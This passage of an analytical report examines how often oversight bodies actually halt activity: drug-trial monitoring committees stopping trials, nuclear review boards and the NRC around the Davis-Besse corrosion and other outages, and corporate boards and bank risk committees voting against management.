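| Stegert and colleagues | 894 approved protocols | 249 (28%) | 9 (1.0%) | 24 (2.7%) | 37 (4.1%) |
| Williams and colleagues | 7,646 registered, with results | 905 (12%) | 193 (2.5%) for all three | | |
| Machado and colleagues | 13,928 registered, in children | 682 (4.9%) | about 6 (0.04%) | about 55 (0.4%) for harm and futility | |

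All four studies count trials that ended, not recommendations to end them. They would therefore count a trial as continued if the sponsor rejected a committee's advice to stop it, and as stopped if the sponsor lost interest in the drug and called the trial futile.

### Whether committees cause the stops

Trials with a monitoring committee seem to end early more often in the registries. At CTTI's workshop, Jonathan Seltzer of ACI Clinical presented figures for mid- and late-stage trials from 2007 to 2013. About 4,900 of the roughly 14,200 trials had a committee. Sponsors terminated 21% of the trials with a committee and 12% of those without.

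Comparing trials with and without committees doesn't by itself show whether committees stop trials that would otherwise have continued, because sponsors don't assign committees at random. In the children's trials that Machado and colleagues studied, 70% of those that reported a death had a monitoring committee, compared with 43% of those that reported none. Trials with dangerous treatments or very sick patients are more likely to have a committee and also more likely to be stopped, whoever makes the decision.

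A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 5% of 1,000 risky trials stop for harm, as do 1% of 1,000 safe ones. Committees make no difference to either rate, but 700 of the risky trials and 300 of the safe ones have them. The 1,000 trials with committees would then have 38 stops, and the 1,000 without would have 22. A reader who saw only those two figures might wrongly credit the committees with the 16 extra stops.

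Another weakness of Seltzer's comparison is that it includes every kind of termination, even those a committee has little to do with, such as when a trial runs out of money. The comparison of halted trials in children looks only at stops that followed from the data. But the share of halts that are due to data can rise simply because fewer trials fail to recruit, and trials with a DMC tend to be larger and spread over more hospitals. As a share of all registered trials, stops due to data were still more common with a DMC, at 0.9% compared with at most 0.4% without one, though the difference in risk between the two groups could easily account for that.

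In the protocols that Stegert and colleagues followed, by contrast, investigators discontinued a smaller share of the trials with a planned board (25%, or 63 of 257) than of those without one (29%, or 186 of 637). The gap is small enough to be chance. It may also reflect recruitment again, because the discontinued trials with no plan for early stopping were mostly small, and many were single-centre trials.

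A committee might even reduce the number of trials that are stopped. *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC* (Snowdon, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 18 members of data monitoring committees (DMCs) for trials in newborn intensive care, who spoke of committees holding or losing their nerve. Someone who sees a cluster of deaths early in a trial may want to end it at once, but an experienced committee can recognise that such clusters often even out. If so, some of a committee's most useful decisions are to continue a trial, and counts of stops don't include those decisions.

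Randomly assigning committees to trials would settle whether they cause stops, but it would be hard to justify in dangerous trials. Comparing trials over time might be more practical. Seltzer's figures show that the share of published trials mentioning a data monitoring committee (DMC) rose from 18% in 2000 to 39% in 2010, a period in which the FDA issued its first full guidance on DMCs. If committees cause stops, the kinds of trial that began using them in those years should have started to stop for harm or futility more often than similar trials that didn't. Better reporting could explain some of the rise in mentions, so a researcher would also need to check the trial protocols.

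### Stopping too early for benefit

A stop for benefit usually brings the drug closer to release, so it is nearly the opposite of a veto, although it counts as a stop in all these studies. Stopping for benefit can also be a mistake, because a committee that stops at the first impressive result will tend to do so when chance has made the drug look better than it is.

Suppose a drug cuts deaths by a fifth, and a committee will stop the trial if chance alone would produce so large a difference between two equal groups less than 2% of the time. After 40 deaths, the trial would stop for benefit only if the split were at least 28 to 12, which would make the drug appear to cut deaths by at least 57%, almost three times the true figure. After 400 deaths, a split of 224 to 176 would be enough, and the apparent reduction would be 21%, close to the true figure. Real committees generally set stricter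 thresholds for early looks than for late ones. This reduces false alarms but increases the exaggeration in trials that do stop early, because stopping then requires an even larger difference.

*Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, a review of 143 such trials, found "implausibly large treatment effects", particularly in trials with few outcome events. The odds of a large effect were 28 times as high in the trials with fewer events, with a margin of error from 11 to 73. The trials were also poorly reported. In 48, it was unclear whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop, and 129 gave no results adjusted for the interim analyses and early stopping.

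Most of these treatments could have worked, only less well than the trials suggested. Continuing a trial also leaves patients in the comparison group without a treatment that the committee has good reason to think is better. The case for waiting is that if a trial stops early, doctors will weigh the treatment's side effects against an exaggerated benefit, and those side effects will have had less time to appear.

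This problem is acute in trials in newborn intensive care. The committee members whom Snowdon and colleagues interviewed were watching for both death and severe disability. Deaths are known within weeks, but it can take years to tell whether a surviving child is disabled. A treatment that seems to save lives at the first interim analysis might turn out to have left more children severely disabled. If the committee had stopped the trial for benefit, the treatment would have come into wider use before anyone knew. The members said that statistical guidance helped, but that they also had to weigh the interests of babies in the trial against those of future babies.

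It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. If the protocols are more reliable than the journals, only about one trial in a hundred stops for benefit. But those trials seem to be heavily overrepresented in the journals doctors read, so they may influence treatment far out of proportion to their number.

### How often sponsors take the advice

In late 2014 the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) surveyed 143 people who work with data monitoring committees, including 76 committee members and 52 people who organise committees, mostly for sponsors. Another 42 people took part in focus groups. CTTI published the results in 2017. Members said that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. They also said they had not felt pressure to reach a particular decision, and that any pressure came from other members.

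This is the best available evidence on overrides, but it is fairly weak. CTTI sent the survey to its own members and contacts and posted it in online groups, and recipients could forward it, so the response rate is unknown. Members who had fallen out with a sponsor may have stopped serving on committees and never received it. Respondents were also describing their own independence, and few people would say theirs was poor.

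The larger difficulty is that most recommendations are to continue, which don't require the sponsor to change anything. Suppose committees make 100 recommendations, of which 96 are to continue and four are to stop, and sponsors reject two of the four. Sponsors would have accepted 98% of all recommendations, which fits "almost always", but only half of the recommendations to stop. The survey doesn't give the share of recommendations to stop that sponsors followed. The sponsors of torcetrapib and evacetrapib did comply, but cases that end with a public announcement are the most likely to become known.

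There are still reasons to think the share is high. Members of ethics committees told CTTI that they ask sponsors to justify any refusal to make a change the DMC recommended. A sponsor that overrode a warning about deaths would have to explain itself to doctors who could withdraw their patients, and perhaps later to a court. These pressures are much weaker when the recommendation is to stop for futility, because the sponsor may still believe the drug will work, and patients are in less danger if it doesn't.

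A focus group in the same project, made up of seven people from the FDA and ethics committees, said that DMCs rarely cause a change to a trial, which "may mean they are being used too often". They also said that DMCs don't meet quickly enough to catch serious safety problems, which sponsors have to report anyway. Like the critic of unused vetoes, the group argued from how rarely committees act, but it concluded that DMCs have little to do.

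Companies sometimes change their plans because they expect an oversight body to object, but this probably affects the number of stops less in drug trials than elsewhere. A company can choose a cautious dose or exclude frail patients because it expects the committee to object. But it can't withdraw a drug to avoid a stop for harm if it doesn't yet know that the drug does harm, and Pfizer learned of the deaths on torcetrapib only when the monitoring committee reported them. So a low rate of stops for harm mostly means either that few trials turn out to be harmful or that committees miss some of the harmful ones. The counts can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has reviewed a large sample of completed trials to see which of them a committee should have stopped.

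Whether a rate of 2% or 3% justifies a committee depends on what would happen without one. In a short trial of a mild treatment, a doctor on the sponsor's staff can review the side effects as they come in. In a trial like torcetrapib's, patients were ill enough to have heart attacks anyway, so the harm showed up only in a comparison that the sponsor was not supposed to see. A statistician whom Snowdon and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction. She thought some DMCs were "almost kind of window dressing" for trials that didn't need them, but that trials in newborn intensive care did need them.

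## How often nuclear safety review boards stop plants

American nuclear plants don't publish records of their safety review boards' decisions, and they have no equivalent of the registries researchers use to count stopped drug trials. When an on-site committee sends back a proposed change or an off-site board objects to a restart, the company records the decision in its own minutes. Operators don't routinely release how many proposals a board reviewed or rejected, so outsiders can't calculate how often it rejects them. This also makes it hard to check an operator's claim that its board is strict or a critic's claim that it approves everything.

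Serious failures at plants lead to investigations, so the public record is much better on cases where a board should have stopped a plant but didn't. The investigations probably make the boards look worse than they are, since nobody investigates a plant where a board member's question led to an early repair. But they show what reviewers at each level knew at the time and what they did about it.

### Four layers of review

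The first two layers of safety review are an on-site committee of plant managers and an off-site board that includes outside members. The operator runs both. They give advice but cannot order a shutdown.

The third layer is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, inspect and grade each plant every couple of years. INPO can't order a shutdown either, but a poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of other chief executives and can raise the plant's insurance premiums. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, although it helped prepare a public report, the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

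Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the legal power to shut a plant down. It can do so if the plant is not meeting its licence conditions and poses an undue risk to the public, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The NRC stations inspectors at each plant, but they have time to follow up only some of the problems operators report.

| Layer | What it can order | What the public can see |
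|---|---|---|
| On-site committee | Nothing; it advises the station manager | Very little; the company keeps the minutes |
| Off-site board | Nothing; it advises senior executives | Very little; the company keeps the minutes |
| INPO | Nothing; it grades plants and presses executives | Very little; plant evaluations are confidential |
| NRC | Repairs, inspections, fines, shutdown | Inspection reports, orders and many letters |

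Much of what outsiders know about the inner layers of review comes from the NRC's files. In 2003, for example, NRC inspectors looked at an agenda of the off-site board at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and sat in on a meeting (NRC, 2004). They went because the plant's reviewers had missed problems.

### Years of deposits at Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's vessel head, a steel lid 18 feet across and six inches thick. Corrosion had eaten through to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had then failed, GAO thought the core would probably have melted.

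The damage began with a leak. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the head and contain the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and leaking water leaves the acid behind when it evaporates. Dry boric acid does little harm to hot steel, and the plant's staff believed that any leak onto the head would boil away at once. But a large enough leak cools the steel around it, so some of the acid stays wet and can eat away several inches of steel a year.

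FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran the plant, traced the build-up of boron on the reactor head in its *Root Cause Analysis Report* of April 2002. An engineer reported excessive boron on the head in 1991. In 1993, an inspection found deposits hanging from the insulation above the head and reddish-brown deposits on the nozzles. Workers washed the head but put it back on the reactor before anyone had checked the result. In 1998, rust-coloured acid was leaking from the small drainage holes around the head's edge. By 2002, about 900 pounds of boric acid lay on the head.

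Staff attributed the deposits to joints higher up, which had leaked acid onto the head for years at Davis-Besse and similar plants, so they did not recognise the new leak. The head was also hard to inspect because there were only about two inches between it and the insulation, and a camera pushed through the drainage holes could not reach the centre. Several similar plants cut larger openings in the early 1990s, but FENOC put the work off for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, according to GAO.

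The industry's calculations had also been reassuring. In 1993 an association of companies with similar reactors estimated that a leaking nozzle might corrode away 1.07 cubic inches of the head's steel a year. At that rate, losing the 125 cubic inches missing at Davis-Besse would have taken more than a century. The association thought a plant could run safely for at least six years with such a leak, and that inspections would find the leak well before then. Art Howell, who led the NRC's task force on the incident, later told the commissioners that FENOC had concluded the worst nozzle had leaked for six to eight years (NRC, 2003).

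### The reviewers inside the company

FENOC's best chance to stop the plant came in the spring of 2000, during a refuelling shutdown. A checklist described the leak onto the head as heavy, noted red and brown deposits, and recommended a detailed inspection. The engineer responsible for the cooling system, who was fairly new to it, got the head partly cleaned. The company classed the problem reports as "Routine", and a supervisor approved the response although it didn't deal with the remaining acid.

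Managers then held a Restart Readiness Review, the last internal check before the plant started up. It had no standard agenda, so senior managers chose the topics they thought important. They didn't ask about the head because they didn't understand how serious its condition was, and the information they received about the cooling system left out the remaining acid. They let the plant restart, and it ran for almost two more years.

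This was a missed stop, since the company's own files described heavy, rust-coloured deposits. But that warning never reached the managers who approved the restart, so a stricter group with the same information might also have approved it.

FENOC's chief operating officer, Lew Myers, said at a meeting in August 2002 that quality assurance staff had warned managers in about 1999 that the plant's analyses of its problems were poor and that the same faults kept coming back (NRC 2002, transcript). Senior managers "didn't do much with that". In 2000, the quality assurance staff wrongly reported that workers had cleaned the head thoroughly. Myers said it was obvious that their reviewer had never really gone to look.

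The plant also had an independent safety engineering group. Shortly before the 2000 shutdown, managers asked the group whether they could wait to cut the larger openings until the second shutdown after that one. Its members seemed uneasy and asked whether the plant could do the work during the 2000 shutdown or the following one, but they eventually agreed to the delay. When the NRC official chairing the meeting suggested that even this group had put production first, a FENOC investigator accepted that it had in this case.

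There is less evidence about the off-site board, which FENOC called the Company Nuclear Review Board. Neither of the main federal reviews was meant to assess it. GAO left FENOC's role to other investigators, and Howell described the NRC task force's review as "primarily introspective". FENOC brought in Darrell Eisenhut, a former senior NRC official, to assess the board, and Myers expected to make some changes based on his assessment.

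The filters on the plant's radiation monitors, which workers normally changed once a month, had begun to clog with rust and boric acid. Staff blamed the rust on Magnaflux, a magnetic powder for finding cracks in metal. In July 1999 the board heard that the time between cleanings would increase because there was less and less Magnaflux, according to the company's timeline in FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002). That November, an outside laboratory found that the particles weren't Magnaflux and had probably come from a steam leak, but nobody at the plant tried very hard to find out what was rusting. Workers were soon changing the filters every day or two at times.

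The board learned of a symptom of the leak almost three years before anyone found the hole, but it was given a wrong explanation and told the problem would fade. The timeline has no entry for anyone bringing the laboratory's result back to the board. Its members could have asked for that result, or at least why the filters were still clogging. It is hard to say whether asking would have led them to the head, since the plant's engineers had already ruled it out as the source of the rust.

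Myers said the board met routinely, but usually not at the plant during refuelling shutdowns, because everyone was too busy. Those shutdowns were the only time anyone could inspect the head closely. He was considering bringing in some members during shutdowns to check how well the plant carried out its inspection programmes, and he doubted that many other operators did this.

### The shutdown order the NRC shelved

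The NRC's inspectors had seen some of the same signs. In 2000 someone at the plant showed the resident inspector a picture of rust and boric acid on the head. He didn't realise how serious it might be, so he didn't fully report it. The NRC regarded FENOC as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and discussed it less at regional meetings. From April 2000 until the discovery of the hole, the plant received only green ratings, the best available.

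The NRC became more worried in 2001, when workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles. Most earlier cracks had run lengthwise, which was less dangerous because the nozzle was unlikely to break off. In August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown. FENOC wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel anyway.

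The case for an earlier inspection was strong. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. FENOC had not recently looked at all its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's licence did not allow any leak of this kind. NRC staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down by the end of December. FENOC resisted, and the NRC shelved the order, according to an account published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group.

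According to GAO, NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for a licence violation. They could get that proof only by inspecting the head, which meant shutting the plant down. They instead drafted the order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance on when to order a shutdown for that reason, so they used the guidance for reviewing licence changes. They first decided that the plant failed several of the safety factors in that guidance, and it isn't clear what later changed their minds.

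GAO's consultants found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and that a proper analysis would have shown it to be too uncertain to be much use. Even that low estimate was higher than the level of risk the agency normally accepted.

On 28 November FENOC agreed to shut down by 16 February 2002. That date was a compromise with no particular connection to safety, almost midway between the NRC's deadline (47 days earlier) and the end of March (43 days later).

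The hole probably grew little during the 47 days, so an inspection in December would have found nearly the same hole. FENOC's investigators estimated that it grew about two inches a year on average, and perhaps four by the end, which would be between a quarter and half an inch over that time. The danger was that the plant kept running for those days with only a damaged lining holding back the water in one spot, and neither the company nor the NRC knew.

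This seems to have been a missed stop. NRC staff had good reason to expect a leak that the licence prohibited, and their own estimate put the risk above the accepted level. Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole, so its size should not count against them. GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because the NRC had recorded so little of its reasoning. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed.

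The task force concluded that the damage was preventable, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department digest. The task force blamed the NRC, the owner and the industry for not following up on problems at other plants. It also criticised the owner for neglecting safety problems and the NRC for not putting together what it already knew. NRC managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

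FENOC's investigators mainly blamed managers who, from the mid-1990s, had concentrated on production and done the minimum that regulations required. They noted that bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety. FENOC said in its *Response to Demand for Information* (2007) that it would have found the leak before the 2000 shutdown if it had properly followed its own programme for controlling boric acid.

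The NRC was much firmer once the plant was shut. In February 2004 it declined to close one item on its restart checklist because staff in several important departments had answered a safety survey more negatively than eight months earlier. It allowed the plant to restart that March, after a two-year shutdown, and ordered annual outside assessments for the next five years. It also fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

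A change in survey answers could delay a restart, even though a probable leak had not been enough to force a shutdown. This was mainly because the burden of proof had shifted. In 2001 the plant would keep running unless the NRC made a case for shutting it down, but in 2004 it would stay shut until FENOC made a case for restarting it.

### Millstone and other year-long outages

At Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, the reviewers' failure concerned a routine practice. For years, workers refuelling the oldest reactor moved all its fuel into a storage pool soon after shutdown, although the plant's safety documents treated moving about a third of it as normal. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, objected in 1992 and took the matter to the NRC in 1995. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were shut, and the NRC found so many other differences between the plant and its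 documents that it required a vote of the commissioners before any reactor could restart. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never restarted.

Comparing a plant with its safety documents is close to the core of an on-site committee's job. The refuelling practice had continued through many shutdowns, so the plant's reviewers had many chances to question it. Perhaps they didn't see it as a change that needed their review, because the plant had always worked that way. NRC staff had known about the practice too.

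In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, counted 51 outages of at least a year at American reactors and attributed most of them to safety problems that had built up over time. Problems that take more than a year to fix have usually existed for a while, so internal reviewers had probably seen many of these before the shutdowns.

But not every one of the 51 long outages means that a board failed to stop a plant when it should have. Some plants were replacing large worn-out parts, and a company that shuts its plant for a year to fix old problems may be doing what a good board would advise. The count also doesn't show which problems a board could have seen, or how many others the boards caught early.

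A later review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, covering 2010, found that many of that year's significant events happened because owners, and often the NRC, tolerated known problems. For example, the owner of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland stopped routinely replacing certain safety parts before it had set up a programme to monitor their wear, a gap any reviewer could have seen by comparing the end of one programme with the start of the next. An electrical device past its service life then failed and disabled important safety equipment.

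### Refusals and shutdowns by the NRC

The NRC used its power more forcefully at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which it ordered to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant's two reactors stayed shut for about two years. Peach Bottom's superintendent chaired their own advisory committee, but it would be unfair to blame the committee's membership for all of this, since a body that mostly reviews proposals and incident reports is unlikely to come across sleeping operators.

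INPO could not have ordered that shutdown, but it still had influence. Early in 1988 it sent the owner a harsh letter about the company's management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

Refusing a licence to a finished or nearly finished plant is rarer still. In January 1984 a licensing board, a panel of judges within the NRC, refused the Byron plant in Illinois an operating licence because the judges did not trust the checks on contractors' work. An appeal panel sent the case back for more evidence in May, and the licensing board approved the plant in October. A count of plants that never opened would omit this refusal, but during those nine months the owner had to produce evidence that contractors had done the work properly.

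These cases don't give a rate of use, partly because it is unclear what to divide by. If 100 reactors run for ten years and the NRC orders one to shut down, the rate is one per 1,000 reactor-years. If only five of those reactors had problems serious enough to justify considering a shutdown, the same order gives a rate of one in five.

Counting orders would also miss many of the NRC's stops. The NRC never issued the order it drafted for Davis-Besse. After workers found the hole, FENOC formally committed to keep the plant shut until it had replaced the head and changed how the plant was run. An operator that expects an order has good reason to shut down voluntarily, because it keeps some control over the terms. It can also avoid a stricter order by offering milder terms, as FENOC did in 2001.

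Stopping many plants at once is harder. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC told the operators of 68 similar reactors to look for the same problem. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Robert Card, an undersecretary at the Energy Department, said losing half the country's reactors for six months would nearly double the need for natural gas, and that "It can't be done." The checks had found no surprises by then, so his claim was not tested.

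### Shutdowns that need no board

The best defence of plant boards is that other safeguards usually act first. A plant's licence sets operating limits, such as how much cooling water may leak. If the plant exceeds a limit and the operators can't correct the problem in the time allowed, they must shut it down without waiting for a committee. A low rate of stops by boards would then mean little, because most of the obvious reasons for a shutdown are handled without them.

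In the spring of 1999, leakage from unidentified sources at the Davis-Besse plant reached about 0.8 gallons a minute, mostly from faulty safety valves. The company shut the plant down without a board having to insist, and repaired the valves before leakage reached the limit of one gallon a minute.

The same limit was useless against the leak that made the hole. FENOC's lower estimate for the worst nozzle was 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. The daily measurement could vary by two to four times that amount for reasons unrelated to any leak. The licence also banned leaks of this kind, but enforcing the ban depended on inspections. Operating limits deal with problems that instruments can measure. A review board is most useful for other problems, such as a set of small oddities that nobody has connected. The reviewers at Davis-Besse missed a problem of that kind.

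Boards may also lead engineers to improve or drop weak proposals before any vote. This seems plausible for a board with respected outside members, but companies don't publish the drafts and emails that would show it. Davis-Besse offers a small reason not to assume it, because the delay in cutting the openings went ahead even though the plant's safety engineering group had asked the right question about it.

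Some plants seem to catch their own problems. In an earlier study, the Union of Concerned Scientists found that most incidents at Surry, Oyster Creek and Oconee were minor, and that staff discovered them quickly and fixed them properly. This evidence is useful because the group is a critic of the industry, but it doesn't separate the boards' work from everyone else's. The group recommended that plants give their internal auditors better training or incentives to identify problems.

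### Changes to the boards' duties

The Nuclear Energy Institute's plan to remove the requirement for off-site boards from plant licences would change the boards' legal position more than their daily work. While a licence requires a board, the NRC can act against an operator that fails to maintain one. Under the plan, the operator would instead base the scale of its board on INPO's standard for independent oversight, which the NRC does not enforce. The institute argues that this would let companies focus the board's work where it is needed. Davis-Besse gives this argument some support, because its board met regularly and still missed the corrosion. But without the requirement, a company that finds its board inconvenient could more easily cut it back.

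The larger recent change is a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the regulator, the NRC, to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. He also told it to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. In 1956 the government set aside doubts about the Fermi reactor from this committee of outside experts. Plant boards don't answer to the committee, so the order doesn't change their formal duties. But if the NRC ends up checking less, more will depend on the boards' own reviews.

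## How often corporate boards and risk committees stop products

Unlike a nuclear plant's review board, a company's board of directors can overrule or dismiss managers. But a company can sell thousands of products without its directors voting on any of them. Nobody seems to have counted how often boards stop products. Researchers have counted how often directors vote against management on any subject, and courts have examined a few boards after a product killed people.

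### What a risk committee may decide

Federal law requires large American banks to have a risk committee and sets out its job. The requirement comes from section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve Board's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014) put it into effect for bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with assets of $50 billion or more. The version in force in July 2026 for those with at least $100 billion is in *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

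The committee must have a written charter, meet at least once a quarter and keep full records of its decisions. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm, and the chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years. The committee approves the bank's risk-management policies and oversees how the bank applies them. It also receives a report at least once a quarter from the chief risk officer, who answers to both the committee and the chief executive.

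The same rule requires senior management to approve each new product before the bank offers it and to consider the product's liquidity risk, which is the danger that the bank can't pay what it owes on time. The full board decides how much of this risk the bank will accept, and senior management judges whether the product stays within that limit.

Suppose a bank wants to offer companies a credit line they can draw on at any time. Its managers conclude that the bank could cope even if many customers drew on their lines at once, and they approve the product. The risk committee might first hear of it in the next quarterly report, by which time the product could have been on sale for almost three months. If the committee is worried, it can tighten the bank's policies, press the chief risk officer or take the matter to the full board, which can order the managers to withdraw the product. The committee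 therefore has only an implied veto, and the product goes out unless somebody objects.

The Federal Reserve proposed requiring specific risk limits for each line of business, which would have come closer to individual products, but the final rule left those limits out, according to Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Enhanced Supervision Becomes Final*. Regulators now mostly expect directors to question management's decisions and recommendations, which O'Keefe, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) call "credible challenge" in *Banking Regulation 2025*.

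Outside banking, OpenAI's safety committee is unusual among committees of directors because it reviews individual models.

### The minutes of eleven companies

Board minutes are normally private, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, obtained one year of complete minutes, from between 2007 and 2009, for each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government owned a large stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. For each of the 2,459 items the directors discussed, Schwartz-Ziv noted whether they made a decision or only heard an update, whether they followed the chief executive's proposal, and whether they asked for more information.

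The directors made 1,422 decisions and departed from management's proposal in 2.5% of them, or about 36. In most of these they accepted part of the proposal. They voted against it outright in about 13, or 0.9% of all decisions. The paper's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but in the paper's tables that is the share of votes that weren't unanimous.

About a quarter of the decisions counted were formalities, such as approving minutes. Leaving these out raises the rate of disagreement only to about 3%.

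Product decisions would mostly fall under the researchers' category of "business issues". The boards made 192 decisions in this category and departed from management's proposal in 1% of them, or about two, which may or may not have concerned products. Directors disagreed more often about pay and staffing or about finance, where the figure was 4.5%.

Two-thirds of the business items never came to a vote. One company had lost an important strategic partner and had to find a new one. The chief executive told the board about the negotiations as they went along, chose the partner, and then explained the choice. The directors' only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

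The boards asked for more information much more often than they voted no. They wanted more information or a further update on 11% of all items, and on 14% of items about a specific business project. Such a request can delay a plan without stopping it, and a count of votes would not show the delay. At two of the companies, for example, management asked the board to approve an expensive early retirement scheme. One board approved it almost at once after hearing only the total cost. The other already had a detailed breakdown of the cost but wanted to know which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them. It approved the scheme at its next meeting, after getting the answers.

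The companies were unusual. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 per meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected better-paid directors to be more active. The minutes also leave out what directors and managers said to each other between meetings. But researchers who interviewed directors of large listed companies, mostly American, have found a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive.

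### Public dissent in China

Since 2004, China's stock market regulator has required listed companies to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains, and why. This gives researchers far more votes to study than private minutes would. *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers 878,193 proposals that the boards of 3,728 companies considered between 2004 and 2019. At least one director dissented on 2,394 of them, or 0.27%.

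In the Israeli minutes, 2.5% of decisions were not unanimous, about nine times the Chinese rate. The samples differ in many other ways, but publicity probably explains part of the gap, because public dissent can harm a Chinese company. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, found that share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% on average around the announcement of a dissent, and that companies then got fewer new bank loans than similar firms. Dissent also almost always led the regulator to investigate. In June 2004, for instance, three independent directors of Ha Ci objected to the company's deals with its controlling shareholders. The regulator opened an investigation immediately and penalised the company and its chairman.

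Managers who foresee these consequences have good reason to settle a disagreement before the vote. Partly for this reason, Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, conjectured that independent directors elsewhere dissent at least as often as those in China. The conjecture is about votes, not private disagreement.

Dissent by independent directors rarely stops a proposal. Jiang and colleagues studied 859 proposals on which an independent director dissented between 2004 and 2012, and 92% of them passed. This is unsurprising, because a proposal needed only a majority and the median board had nine members, three of them independent. In most cases only one independent director objected, and even if all three had, the other six members could still have passed the proposal.

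About 69 of the 859 disputed proposals must have failed. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissent occurred at 0.6% of board meetings, and a survey they cite found that boards considered 3.6 proposals per meeting. These figures imply roughly 365,000 proposals over the period, so about one in 5,000 failed after an independent director dissented. The failed proposals probably did not involve unsafe products, since most of the disputed proposals were about investments and mergers, deals with related companies, accounting, or the appointment of directors and executives.

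Directors seem to dissent when they have less to lose. Those in their first three-year term were less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. The hope of a second term gave them a reason to keep quiet, because boards reappointed 45% of dissenters and 56% of the others. The journal version of Khanna and Ma's study, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), found more dissent after the chair who had appointed the director had left, and in the last 60 days before either the chair or the director left. At those times, the director has less obligation to the chair or little to lose. Directors who dissented tended to give mild reasons and rarely criticised management openly.

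Fear of punishment, by contrast, makes directors more likely to dissent. Ding and colleagues found that directors who had served on a board with someone the regulator later penalised for negligence became about twice as likely to vote against management, and the effect lasted for several years. The later journal version, *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, which appeared no earlier than November 2025, reached the same conclusion. Even if dissent doubled everywhere, it would still affect only about one proposal in 185.

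Heavier penalties can also drive objectors away. In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, Yang studied a Chinese securities law that greatly raised the fines for failing to detect false accounts. More directors resigned, particularly from companies that were more likely to misreport, and many resignations followed a dissent over financial reporting. A resignation may warn investors, but it also removes the director most likely to object to the next proposal.

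The table sets out the different kinds of action, which are easy to confuse when someone quotes a single rate.

| What the board or director did | Source | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for more information | Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach | 270 of 2,459 items | 11% |
| Changed or reshaped a plan | Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach | 228 of 2,459 items | 9% |
| Did not fully accept management's proposal | Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach | about 36 of 1,422 decisions | 2.5% |
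| The same, on business issues | Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach | about 2 of 192 decisions | 1% |
| At least one director dissented | Ding and colleagues | 2,394 of 878,193 proposals | 0.27% |
| The proposal failed after an independent director dissented | Jiang and colleagues | about 69 of 859 disputed proposals | 8% |

None of these figures is the rate at which boards or committees stop products. The second row comes from a category Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call "initiatives," which ranges from small amendments to new policies the directors developed themselves.

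### Acting through managers

Many directors would say that a board controls a company by choosing its chief executive and changing plans before they come to a vote, so votes are the wrong thing to count. They would see a formal defeat for management as a sign that something has already gone wrong.

The Israeli minutes give this view some support. Directors took an initiative on 25 of the 68 items about appointing or dismissing executives (37%), compared with 42 of the 587 items about business issues (7%). Four of the 11 companies replaced their chief executive or were doing so during the year. At least two of these departures might have looked voluntary from outside, but the board had forced them. In one case, the chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at running the company day to day. Some directors privately told the chief executive that they wanted a change, and the company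 later announced that the chief executive was leaving for a new job.

Two other boards each thought their chief executive's proposed budget was far too large. Before voting, one board insisted on a new budget with big cuts. The other approved the budget unchanged after its chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence. The power to dismiss a chief executive can therefore make a board less willing to object, if every objection starts to look like a threat of dismissal.

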